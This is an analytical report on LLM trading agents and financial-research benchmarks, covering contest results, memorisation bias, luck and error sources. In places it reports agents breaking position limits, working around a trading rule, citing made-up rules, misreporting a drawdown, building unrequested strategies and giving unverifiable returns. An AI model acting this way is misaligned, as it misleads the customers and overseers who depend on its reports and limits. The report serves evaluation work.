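In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell after the end of their models' training data. They tested five published agent designs using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021, a period covered by the model's training data, and in the second half of 2024, after that data ended. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8 and 13.4 percent.

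The Sharpe ratio fell by between 51.48 percent, for the QuantAgent design, and 62.23 percent, for FinCON. Total returns fell by 50 to 72 percent, so an agent that earned 30 percent in the first period would have earned 8 to 15 percent in the second.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a given day. On average, the models got 85 percent of the points on questions about prices and 93 percent on questions about how stocks reacted to events. A model that remembers Tesla's fall after Elon Musk bought Twitter can sell at the right time without analysing any news.

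Memory may not explain the whole drop, because two markets that rise equally can still suit different strategies. Other work in the survey by Ren and colleagues suggests that memory has a smaller effect. The ChronoGPT-Instruct models, one for each year, were trained only on text published by then. A strategy based on them had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. According to the survey, this implies that at least 54 to 62 percent of the apparent ability to predict returns was genuine.

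The size of the bias therefore varies, and a developer can't correct a backtest by cutting the result in half. Data from after the model's training is safer, but a newly released model has only a few months of it.

### The main contests

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 runs with real money. In its first season, six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid for 17 days, with up to 20x leverage. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final results. Qwen3-Max gained 22.32 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 4.89 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.81 percent, Grok 4 45.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.71 percent and GPT-5 62.66 percent. Together, the six accounts lost about 28 percent.

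In the next round, Season 1.5, eight models traded tokens that follow US technology stocks. Each model had four $10,000 accounts, each with different instructions: a baseline, a defensive mode with strict stop-losses, a mode that showed rivals' results, and a mode with high leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor. The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 34.59 percent in the mode that showed rivals' results. Its return across all four modes was 12.11 percent, so its other three accounts averaged less than 5 percent.

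Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. SUI Group, which has invested $3 million in Nof1, expects the company to enter its own models, with web search and more time to reason.

Two research groups ran contests with simulated portfolios in 2025. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models. Each agent made one decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide money among 15 US stocks and cash. The models also bet on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on whether events will happen.

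In 2026, the University of Hong Kong gave ten models $100,000 each to trade for six weeks, mainly in currencies. HKU's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced the results on 14 July but doesn't specify whether the money was real. LiveMACE, the paper-trading test in which GPT-5.4 broke many rules, also ran in spring 2026.

| Contest | Period | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 18 October to early November 2025 | Real | +22.3% (Qwen3-Max) to −62.7% (GPT-5) |
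| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 20 November to early December 2025 | Real | 6 of 32 accounts in profit; Grok 4.20 best |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla only | August and September 2025 | Pretend | +40.8% to −38.7%, both with GPT-4.1 |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | Pretend | +6.3% (GPT-4.1) to +1.8% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | Pretend | +20.5% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to −57.6% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
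| Hong Kong currency test | Six weeks from April 2026 | Not specified | +9.9% (Qwen3.5 Plus) to −15.1% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| LiveMACE, rule-following accounts | 13 April to 13 May 2026 | Pretend | +5.8% (DeepSeek V3.2) to +3.1% (Grok 4.20) |

The newest models in these contests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. The results may not apply to stronger models such as the GPT-6 versions in Robinhood's built-in agents.

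Qian and colleagues conclude that agents consistently beat buying an asset and holding it. On Tesla, however, buying and holding gained 46.88 percent, more than any agent did. Part of the gap may come from the paper's scoring formula, under which an agent earns nothing on days when it chooses "hold", even if it bought the stock the day before.

They also conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model. The Tesla results seem to support this, since GPT-4.1 produced both the best and the worst return, in different designs. But one of the four designs, HedgeFundAgent, had identical results with every model, including a loss of exactly 29.15 percent on Tesla. Five models are unlikely to have agreed on every decision for two months, so they may have had no influence on this agent's trades. If so, including it exaggerates the importance of design.

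### Too many trades and very large bets

Agents with identical instructions can trade at very different rates. In the Season 1.5 mode that showed agents their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, or roughly 100 a day. If we assume an average trade of $5,000 and a cost of 5 basis points per trade, Grok would have paid about $400 and Qwen about $3,500, more than a third of its starting money.

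Frequent trading doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model family. Qwen3-Max won Season 1 with only 43 trades, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and lost more than half its money. In Hong Kong, Grok-4.1 Fast made around 200 trades, while DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made over 1,000.

The organisers' instructions also affect these habits. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes trial runs in which agents took tiny profits so often that fees dominated the results. Nof1 then introduced leverage and changed the prompt to require an exit plan for each trade and encourage fewer, larger positions. These changes probably reduced overtrading but made each mistake more expensive.

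In Season 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed bets worth several times its account. On 19 October 2025, with an account worth $10,259, it bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at 20x leverage. By the next morning, its account was worth $12,296 and it held $91,000 in three cryptocurrencies, all bets that prices would rise. If all three had fallen by 1 percent, it would have lost about 7 percent of the account.

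Nof1 presents this trade as an example of discipline because Claude kept to its exit plan through 443 consecutive checks and the position closed at its profit target. If the stop worked, the plan limited the loss on the bitcoin trade to about $1,000. In the log, however, the stops on bitcoin and ether have order numbers, while the third position, in XRP, has only "-1". This may mean the XRP stop existed only in Claude's plan, like the missing stops in DXAP.

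Other agents were cautious. In Hong Kong, GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished close to break-even. If an agent invests a fifth of its account, a 10 percent move in the market changes the account's value by only 2 percent. The result is reassuring about how much risk GPT-5.4 takes, but it is not evidence that it would trade well with larger positions.

A model's caution on one day can also be a misleading guide to its overall performance. When US stocks dropped sharply on 10 October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest loss of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench because it had moved money into cash. But it finished the contest with the second-lowest stock return, 1.95 percent, and its returns fluctuated slightly more than those of most other models.

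### The top earner made the most faulty tool calls

LiveMACE recorded how agents reached their decisions as well as how much they earned. In one set of accounts, each agent had to find suitable tools in a large collection, call them correctly and use the results. Zhao and colleagues combined several measures of how well the agents did this into a score from 0 to 1.

Grok 4.20 earned the highest return in these accounts but had the lowest tool score, 0.760, compared with 0.894 for GPT-5.4. Only 67 percent of Grok's tool calls were valid, compared with 99.8 percent of GPT-5.4's. Invalid calls may cost an account's owner little in a month of rising prices, but they could be expensive when the agent needs to close a losing position.

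The ranking by return was also unstable. Over the 30 days, pairs of models swapped places 21 times when ranked by return and never when ranked by tool score. With the rule-following accounts, they swapped 19 times by return and 8 times by rule score.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily useful, because it may consistently measure something irrelevant. A Qwen model also graded part of the tool score and gave its highest average marks to Qwen3-Max. The share of valid calls is more convincing because software counted it and a failed call is clearly a fault.

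GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often exceeded the limit on how much of the account they could put into one asset because they added up their exposure incorrectly. Suppose the limit is 30 percent and an agent already has 20 percent of its account in Nvidia. An order for another 15 percent breaks the limit, but an agent that checks only the new order will not detect the violation. If Nvidia then rises, the agent makes money and its return does not reveal the error.

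Contests that rank agents by return can also reward extra risk. Splitting the work among several agents raised returns by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points for three of the four models tested, but all four models' portfolios fell further from their peak value.

### Why six weeks can't separate skill from luck

Suppose an agent with $10,000 is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 5 percent a year. Luck also moves its results relative to the market, with a standard deviation of 10 percent a year. Six weeks contain about 30 of the year's 252 trading days, so:

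expected gain from skill = $10,000 × 5% × 30/252 ≈ $60

typical swing from luck = $10,000 × 10% × √(30/252) ≈ $345

After six weeks, this skilled agent still has a 43 percent chance of being behind the market. A longer test helps only slowly, because the expected gain from skill grows in proportion to time while the typical swing from luck grows with the square root of time. The expected gain would take 16 years to reach twice the typical swing, a common standard for ruling out luck.

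Picking the winner afterwards makes the problem worse. If ten agents had no skill and their luck was independent, the best of them would on average finish six weeks about $530 ahead of the market. Each of the 11 contests tracked by the blog Flat Circle had at least one profitable model, but that is weak evidence of skill, partly because the best of several models can do well by luck. The median model made money in only two of the contests.

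The stock results in LiveTradeBench could be almost entirely luck. The portfolios had a volatility of about 10 percent a year, which means a typical swing of 4.5 percent over 50 trading days. The gap between the best and worst of the 21 models was also 4.5 percentage points. The models held many of the same stocks, so much of the luck was shared. But even if their returns had a correlation of 0.9, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst of 21 equally skilled models.

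The 25-point gap in Hong Kong could also arise without any difference in skill. Over six weeks, the best and worst of ten equally skilled agents would end up about that far apart if their results were independent and had a volatility of 24 percent a year, which traders can reach with modest leverage on currencies. HKU Business School itself warns against treating six weeks as a measure of long-term ability. Its announcement is also inconsistent about the winner, since one passage credits Kimi K2.5 rather than Qwen with the strongest return.

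A Qwen model won both Season 1 and the Hong Kong test, but this could be luck. Six companies entered models in both contests, and if every entrant had an equal chance, the probability that the same company would win both is one in ten. DeepSeek V3.2 was much less consistent. It came last in Hong Kong and first in LiveMACE's rule-following accounts, though both tests began in April 2026.

A contest's standings can change quickly. Less than two and a half days into Season 1, Claude's account was up 22.96 percent, slightly more than Qwen's winning return, but it ended the season down 30.81 percent.

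Yu and colleagues also tested for skill by recalculating returns as if each agent had acted several days late. If the decisions were random, a delay shouldn't matter. Delays cost about 2 percent on Polymarket but made almost no difference in stocks. The agents may have reacted usefully to news about the Polymarket bets, although 17 of the 21 still lost money there.

The same noise weakens a popular conclusion from these contests, that models better at other tasks are not better traders. In LiveTradeBench, the correlation between a model's stock return and its score on LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, was only 0.054. If the ranking by return is mostly luck, this correlation would be close to zero even if stronger models traded better. Seventeen days of results are also too few to support the title of Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

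### What live contests are good for

The organisers have a strong case for running contests anyway. A model can't have memorised next week's prices, whereas fixed exams leak into training data and soon stop distinguishing between models. Nof1 adds that trading with real money exposes agents to fees, imperfect fills and traders trying to profit from their mistakes. Anyone can check Season 1's trades on Hyperliquid, so the company can't hide the bad ones. Nof1 also said during the season that early successes might be luck and that one run couldn't show which model was best.

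Contests are good at detecting common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of losing most of its money in two weeks, 32 independent accounts have a 97 percent chance of including at least one such loss. If the risk is 1 percent, that chance falls to 28 percent. The chance of catching a rare failure is probably even lower in practice, because accounts that trade in the same two weeks face the same market. An accident like Lobstar Wilde's, which required a crash, lost memory and a person begging for money, could easily be absent from every contest so far.

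Contests can also reveal rule-breaking and misreadings if the organisers record and examine the agents' decisions. In Nof1's trial runs, several models read price data in the wrong order, even though the prompt included a note that the newest prices came first. In one trial, a temporary rule barred agents from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the limit. It then changed its plan unnecessarily to get around the rule and went back to holding. Nof1 found these problems in the logs and would have found them just as well with pretend money.

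Contests are a weaker test of whether language models can trade profitably at all. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that contest agents lack the private research and fast execution of a large hedge fund and would probably do better inside one. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital expects that anyone whose agent does work will keep quiet about it, so public contests may miss the successes. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that models need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance. He may be right, but Nof1 has a commercial interest in that claim because it plans to sell a system for building trading agents.

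新浪网 reports plans for a longer Season 2 with comparisons to simple strategies such as buying and holding. Running many copies of each model would also help, because identical agents at DXRG got different results. With only one account per model, the organisers can't distinguish that kind of instability from a difference between models. With 20 copies of each, they could report how often a model loses half its money or breaks a limit, which matters more to an owner than which copy happened to win.

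## Where errors enter financial research and calculation

Errors in research and calculation are easier to diagnose than losses in a trading contest, which the organisers can seldom trace to one mistake. Research and calculation tasks have known answers, so an examiner can compare an agent's work with a reference solution and find the step where they differ. Agents in these tests do only the work that comes before an order, such as finding Halden's earnings and comparing them with the forecast.

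### From 46.8 to 69.5 percent

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tested models on 537 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst gets, from a company's quarterly revenue to how much it could borrow for acquisitions. The agents could search the web and the SEC's database of company filings. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 46.8 percent, with all nine question types weighted equally.

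Some of the weaker models failed in obvious ways. GPT-4o Mini often called the same search tool repeatedly even though the tool kept returning errors. Llama 4 Maverick tried to extract information from documents that didn't exist.

Scores have risen since. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.37 percent on a revised version in May 2026, according to *Finance Agent v1.1* from Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark. Vals AI then replaced many easy look-up questions with harder ones. In June, its *Finance Agent v2* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash first with 57.86 percent. The best scores were above 70 percent for summarising filings and extracting figures, but only about 23 percent for building financial models and analysing past takeovers. The current version is 2.1. On 19 November, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.47 percent, Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56 and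 Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.85.

The rise from 46.8 to 69.47 percent isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the test changed. Version 2 has harder questions and tighter numerical tolerances, which lower scores, but it also gives partial credit, which raises them. A total score also doesn't show where the agents lost the other 30 percent.

### The first missed step

*DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with 492 tasks drawn from consulting work. Agents were given about 2 million records on Chinese companies, industries and government policies, with missing values, mixed units and few explanations of what the columns meant. In one task, the agent must determine whether a company's revenue exceeded the total for its industry in its province. For each task, experts wrote down the intermediate results, or milestones, that lead to the answer.

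Eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 ran in OpenClaw, the harness that Lobstar Wilde used. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.4 percent, and the others scored between 23.4 and 45.8 percent. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, but it ran with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, so its score probably understates what it can do.

For each failed run, Zhang and colleagues recorded the first milestone the agent missed. Most agents often failed at the very first milestone, which was usually a basic piece of evidence such as a company's industry or the number of firms in a sector. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to fail later.

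The same pattern would appear if every step were equally hard, so it doesn't prove that gathering evidence is the hardest part. Suppose a task has five steps and an agent has a 30 percent chance of failing at each step it reaches. Then 36 percent of its failures happen at the first step and only 9 percent at the fifth, because few runs get that far. With a 10 percent chance per step, the shares are 24 and 16 percent, so more of a better agent's failures happen at later steps.

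A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 30 tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus had failed and removed the errors and irrelevant files from the data. The model then scored 20 percent on the easy tasks, 33 percent on the medium ones and zero on the hard ones. With a full description of the columns as well, it scored 40, 45 and 20 percent. Some of this improvement may be luck, since a second attempt at a failed task sometimes succeeds anyway. But difficulty finding and understanding the data caused some of the failures, and even with clean, labelled data the model failed most of the tasks.

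The first missed milestone can also suggest the wrong cause. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to rank provinces as locations for drug manufacturing. One of the four measures was a province's share of the country's drug-industry policies. Claude divided by 602, the number of policies on all subjects, instead of 80. It ranked Jiangsu first with a score of 0.80, but the correct answer was Shanghai with 0.92.

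By Zhang and colleagues' description of the task, the 602 can't have caused the wrong ranking they attribute to it. The task rescales each measure so that the lowest province gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If three provinces have 1, 6 and 11 policies, their rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1 whether Claude divides by 80 or by 602. Something else must have put Jiangsu ahead, perhaps the research spending figures, where Claude had trouble processing one province's impossible average of 19,960 percent. A developer who fixed only the first missed milestone would still get the wrong province.

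### Missing facts and incomplete totals

After their first failure, agents behaved differently depending on the kind of step. The table gives the two most common endings. In most of the remaining runs, the agent ran out of time or stopped without a usable answer.

| Step where the agent first failed | Gave a wrong answer | Admitted it couldn't find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | 37.2% | 45.7% |
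| Counting or adding up a group | 69.0% | 10.6% |
| Finding and counting policies | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| Comparing values | 63.1% | 15.5% |
| Ranking | 56.9% | 25.0% |
| Calculating an average or ratio | 56.8% | 22.2% |

The likely reason is that a failed look-up returns nothing, while a sum nearly always returns a number, even when some of the data are missing. Suppose Halden has food sales of $50 million in each of 12 regions, and two regions are missing from the data. An agent that searches for one of the missing regions gets an empty result and can report it. An agent that adds up the column gets $500 million instead of $600 million, with no error message.

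These wrong totals are silent failures, but the agents didn't necessarily invent them. Claude's 602 was a real number from the right file, unlike the made-up rules that agents cited in live trading. A reviewer who checks only whether a figure appears in the data would accept the 602.

Agents catch some errors of this kind when the result is absurd. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated that the typical Chinese carmaker's yearly revenue was 51,601 times its assets. It then found that the companies had reported in different units, converted them and got the correct ratio, 0.59. But if two regions' sales are missing from a total, the total looks normal and nothing prompts the agent to check it.

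### Long chains of questions

Financial questions often depend on one another. An agent may have to find which of two companies grew faster, then the date of that company's report, then which fund had done best by that date. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 questions that needed one to six such steps. It ran models from late 2025 in 20 configurations, with search tools, and compared them with human experts.

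Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning scored highest among the models, at 67.3 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the experts. The gap was wider on six-step questions, at 31.1 percent against 64.4 percent. These scores include some credit for correct intermediate answers.

To find out why agents failed, Wu and colleagues sampled a fifth of the failed runs at each level of difficulty and labelled the first major error in each:

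| First major error | Share of failures | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 38% | The agent tackles steps in an unworkable order or keeps repeating one that fails |
| Tool misuse | 31% | It asks a share-price tool for the date a company went public, or enters a wrong parameter |
| Invented information | 17% | It fills a gap with a plausible guess and builds on it |
| Misread results | 14% | It takes an irrelevant fact in a tool's output for the answer |

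The researchers conclude that long chains amplify small errors. For some models, that is enough to explain the decline. Claude scored 81.3 percent on one-step questions, and six independent steps at that rate would all succeed 29 percent of the time, close to its actual score of 31.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on one-step questions, at 86.3 percent. That rate predicts 41 percent for six steps, but the model scored 9.3 percent. Small independent errors can't explain a drop that large, so this model probably lost track of the plan as the chain grew.

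An agent often has to reason through several steps before a trade. For example, it may have to identify a company, find its latest results, find the matching forecast, compare the two and work out a position size. Each of these five steps after the first uses the answer to an earlier one.

### When the right number has the wrong date

Dates go wrong in two runs that Wu and colleagues print as successes. In one, the agent needed the release date of a Chinese company's 2023 annual report, but the data tool returned the 2024 report. The agent noticed, changed the dates in its search and got the right report, which the tool dated to 22 April 2025. It gave that date as its answer, although it had just noted that the 2023 report came out in 2024. In the log, the 2024 report is dated April 2024, eight months before the end of the year it covers, so the tool or the paper may have swapped the two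 dates. If the tool swapped them, the agent accepted a wrong date after catching the earlier error.

The first step in the other run was to find the date of the third release of eurozone inflation figures in 2023. The tool listed figures for January to June but gave no release dates for March and April. The agent counted to the third date on the list, 16 June, which belonged to the figure for May. The March and April figures must have come out earlier, so 16 June can't have been the third release. The run still counted as a success because only the final answer had to be right, and the last question was a choice between two funds. Either the reference solution contains the same mistake or the agent reached the right fund from a wrong date.

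With live data, the most natural version of this error is mistaking last quarter's figure for the current one. Suppose the customer from the earlier example again tells the agent to buy $2,000 of Halden if quarterly earnings beat the forecast. Analysts expect $1.08 a share. Before the market opens, Halden reports $0.98, and the stock falls from $40 to $36.80. The "latest quarterly earnings" field in the agent's data tool still shows the previous quarter's $1.12 because the provider hasn't updated it.

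1. The agent compares $1.12 with $1.08 and concludes that Halden beat the forecast by 3.7 percent. In fact it missed by 9.3 percent.
2. The agent sees that the price has dropped 8 percent after apparently good results and decides that the market has overreacted.
3. It buys 54 shares at $36.80 for $1,987.20, just inside the customer's limit.
4. It places a stop-loss order 5 percent lower, at $34.96. The stock keeps falling, the order sells the shares near that price, and the customer loses about $99.
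5. The agent writes in its memory that Halden has now beaten the forecast two quarters running, a false note that will remain after the provider corrects the field.

The customer's instruction ruled out this purchase, but the agent's arithmetic was all correct and the order would pass a check on cash or size. Because the agent used a stale figure, it treated the fall in price as a reason to buy rather than a warning.

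Software could prevent this by storing every figure with the period it covers and checking that the earnings and the forecast are for the same quarter before comparing them. Checking when the tool fetched the data wouldn't help, because the agent fetched the old figure that morning.

### Spreadsheets that are complete and wrong

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer work. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent must build a whole financial model in a spreadsheet from the instructions and data provided. The longest would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The researchers ran 20 agents, which combined eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with different harnesses.

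The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed only 16 percent of the tasks, but a pass also required a well-organised spreadsheet that others could check and reuse. Judged on the numbers alone, the most accurate agent got every answer right in 59 percent of the tasks rated medium or harder, and in 45 percent of the hard ones.

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong number and assigned it a cause:

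| Cause | Share of faulty attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying staff a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit figure that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
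| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100 percent |

One task was to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days and then value the company. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. One question asked how much money had flowed in from shareholders. The correct answer was $26.4 million (assuming the accounts are in dollars), but seven agents gave the total balance of shareholders' capital, $933.6 million. Both numbers appear in a correct model. Because seven agents misread the question in the same way, its wording may be partly to blame, although the researchers had revised the instructions to remove ambiguities.

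The causes of faulty attempts differed between two groups of agents. Among the 12 that ran on Claude and GPT models, which did better overall, 85 percent of faulty attempts came from misreading or poor judgment and 13 percent from building or delivering the financial model. Among the eight that ran on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52 and 47 percent.

The stronger agents may have been wrong about as often as the weaker ones. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of the stronger group's faulty attempts, 52 percent of the weaker group's, and 72 percent across all 20 agents. These figures are consistent only if the stronger group, which made up 60 percent of the agents, produced about 61 percent of the faulty attempts. Poeltl and colleagues report that the stronger group got the numbers wrong on fewer tasks. But if all these percentages cover the same attempts,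 the number of faulty attempts per agent differed between the groups by at most about a tenth, even allowing for rounding.

The stronger and weaker agents failed at nearly equal rates, but the stronger ones failed through misreading or poor judgment roughly one and a half times as often. This may be because they finish more spreadsheets, not because they understand instructions less well. Each faulty attempt is counted under only one cause, and when an agent leaves answers blank, it's impossible to tell from the spreadsheet whether it also misread the task. Misreadings are easier to detect in finished spreadsheets.

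### Why the percentages can't be pooled

The failure categories in these studies don't match, so their results can't be put in order and read as a trend. Tool misuse caused 31 percent of failures among the late-2025 models in FinHopper, while building and delivery errors caused 13 percent among the strongest agents in MBABench-2.0. If an agent retrieves a report for the wrong year, FinHopper's examiners could call it tool misuse because a date parameter was wrong. In DataClawBench it would be a failed look-up, and in MBABench-2.0 it might be a misreading of the instructions.

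The percentages also have different bases. The 46.8 and 69.47 percent from the Finance Agent benchmarks are scores over all questions. FinHopper's 38 percent for planning is a share of a sample of failures, so if an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, planning errors would cause it to fail about 15 percent of all tasks. DataClawBench's 69 percent is a share of a narrower group, the failed runs that first went wrong while counting or adding. An error's share of failures can also rise without the error becoming more common. If an agent makes 30 misreadings and 30 building errors in 100 tasks, and an update removes 25 of the building errors, the share of misreadings rises from 50 to 86 percent.

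The contrast within MBABench-2.0 is better evidence because both groups did the same tasks and the same researchers classified the errors. But it compares different companies' models at one time, rather than one model before and after an improvement. The groups also used different products. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic had Excel add-ins in the test, so better software may explain some of the stronger group's success in delivering a working file.

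### Why better models can be harder to check

*DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tests agents on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, met 57.6 percent of the experts' criteria. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed the decision and didn't act on it. Similarly, some trading agents in DXAP calculated their distance to liquidation but kept the same position size.

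Errors in building a spreadsheet tend to leave signs, such as a blank cell or an error code, that a reviewer can spot without knowing anything about the company. But if an agent misreads its instructions and pays everyone double, the spreadsheet is still complete, the formulas work and the accounts balance. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to go back to the instructions and work out independently what they mean.

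To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of building and delivery errors but only 30 percent of misreadings and lapses of judgment. About 39 of every 100 faulty spreadsheets from the weaker group would get past the reviewer, compared with about 60 of every 100 from the stronger group. The stronger agents would have to produce about a third fewer faulty spreadsheets than the weaker ones for the same number to get past.

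The agents' own checks can miss errors. In one spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another, Grok 4.6 built a warning light that counted only the cells marked "FAIL", so it still read "OK" if a check broke and showed an error code. Poeltl and colleagues found this fault in dozens of spreadsheets from several agents.

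A second agent might help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Seven agents confused the shareholders' balance with the year's inflow, so a customer who had asked two of them would have received the same wrong number twice and trusted it more. It would probably be more useful to have the agent state its interpretation before it starts, for example "I will compare July–September earnings of $1.12 with a forecast of $1.08". Someone who knows that Halden has just reported $0.98 can spot that error without opening the spreadsheet.

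## How grading rules treat a nearly correct answer

Grading rules differ in how much credit they give to work that contains a mistake. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) graded the same 150 sessions of financial work under three rules. Thirty-five sessions succeeded under the most lenient rule, 17 under a stricter one and none under the strictest.

In each session, an agent had to turn a vague request into a tested trading strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 played the user, who had a complete strategy in mind: which stocks to pick, when to be in the market, how to divide the money, how to limit losses, how to place orders and what costs to assume. The user opened with a single idea and revealed other details only when the agent asked about them or proposed something. The agent received no data, so it had to find prices and company figures itself, use nothing dated after a set cutoff, write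 its own backtest and deliver the results with a report.

This design allows silent failures that most tests rule out. If examiners state the whole task, supply the data and hide later prices, an agent can't build a strategy nobody asked for, rely on unverified figures or use those later prices to choose its trades.

Cao and colleagues tested four coding agents: Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5), Kimi Code (Kimi K3) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each agent attempted ten tasks three times. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 also attempted them without tools.

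### Three graders, three results

The first grader was the simulated user, who approved a session or walked away. The other graders added veto checks, and a session that failed any of these failed overall, whatever its other scores. A language model decided four of the 15 vetoes by reading the conversation and the delivered work. Programs decided the other 11, some jointly with a language model, by checking dates, comparing the strategy with the user's and recalculating results.

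| Agent | User approved | Also passed the language model's vetoes | Passed all 15 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10 of 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 9 of 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi Code | 6 of 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 without tools | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 of 150 | 17 | 0 |

The choice of grader also changes the ranking. Gemini CLI tied for first place on user approval, but the language-model grader rejected all ten of the sessions that users had approved.

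On a sample of sessions, the language model judge agreed with two finance experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other. It still passed faulty work because it assessed what the agent had written without recalculating the numbers. The simulated users were easier to satisfy. They were supposed to approve a backtest only if its results could be traced to dated trades and prices, but in 29 of the 35 sessions they approved, the agent had failed to provide one or both.

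In one Kimi Code session, the agent made two errors that a user could miss. The user wanted a short-term reversal strategy, which buys stocks that have recently fallen in the hope of a rebound, but the agent ranked stocks by their 21-day momentum, which favours those that have risen. The agent also reported a maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, of 18.96 percent and said this figure came from the record of the account's value that it delivered. The drawdown in that record was 21.91 percent.

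For an account that peaked at $10,000, the difference is only $295. But the user had asked for a stop at 20 percent, and the reported figure implied that the account never fell that far, when it had fallen further. The stop may still have been in place, because prices can jump past one overnight. Either way, the user needed to know that the account had fallen past the stop, but approved the session. The session earned 47.9 points out of 100 before the vetoes, compared with an average of 21.0 for the agents' unapproved sessions.

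### Where 120 agent sessions failed

Leaving out the model without tools, Cao and colleagues followed the remaining 120 sessions through four steps:

| Requirement | Sessions that met it | Sessions that met it and every earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is the one the user wanted | 25 | 25 |
| The data stop at the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| Each trade comes after the signal for it | 63 | 14 |
| The trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

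Most agents failed at the first step because they asked too few questions. They raised only 54 to 64 percent of the details missing from the opening request. When a detail never came up, the agents got it wrong in the strategy they delivered 66 to 83 percent of the time.

The zero at the last step combines two problems. In five sessions, all by Codex, the program could at least partly rebuild the returns, but they didn't match the reported ones. In most of the others, it had too little information to rebuild them. If an agent reports a 12 percent return without a list of trades, the return may be right, but nobody can check it.

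This matters most for the best sessions. In 10 of the 17 that the language model would have accepted, the only vetoes the agents failed were the recalculation and two checks on whether the work was complete enough to audit. These agents had built the right strategy and respected the cutoff. A veto treats their unverifiable results like results known to be false, which makes sense for someone about to invest but exaggerates how much the agents got wrong.

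### Whether the rules are too strict

Two of the vetoes, the process check and the audit check, may be bad tests because they barely distinguish good agents from bad ones. All 120 agent sessions failed the process check, and 119 failed the audit check. Without these two checks, two of the 150 sessions would have passed, both by Codex.

However, the returns reported in those two sessions did not match the trades. The recalculation veto only requires the agent to deliver trades and prices, and a mismatch lowers the score without failing the session. Without the completeness checks, both reports would therefore have passed with unreliable returns. The rules were too lenient about mismatched returns, and two overly strict checks happened to compensate for this.

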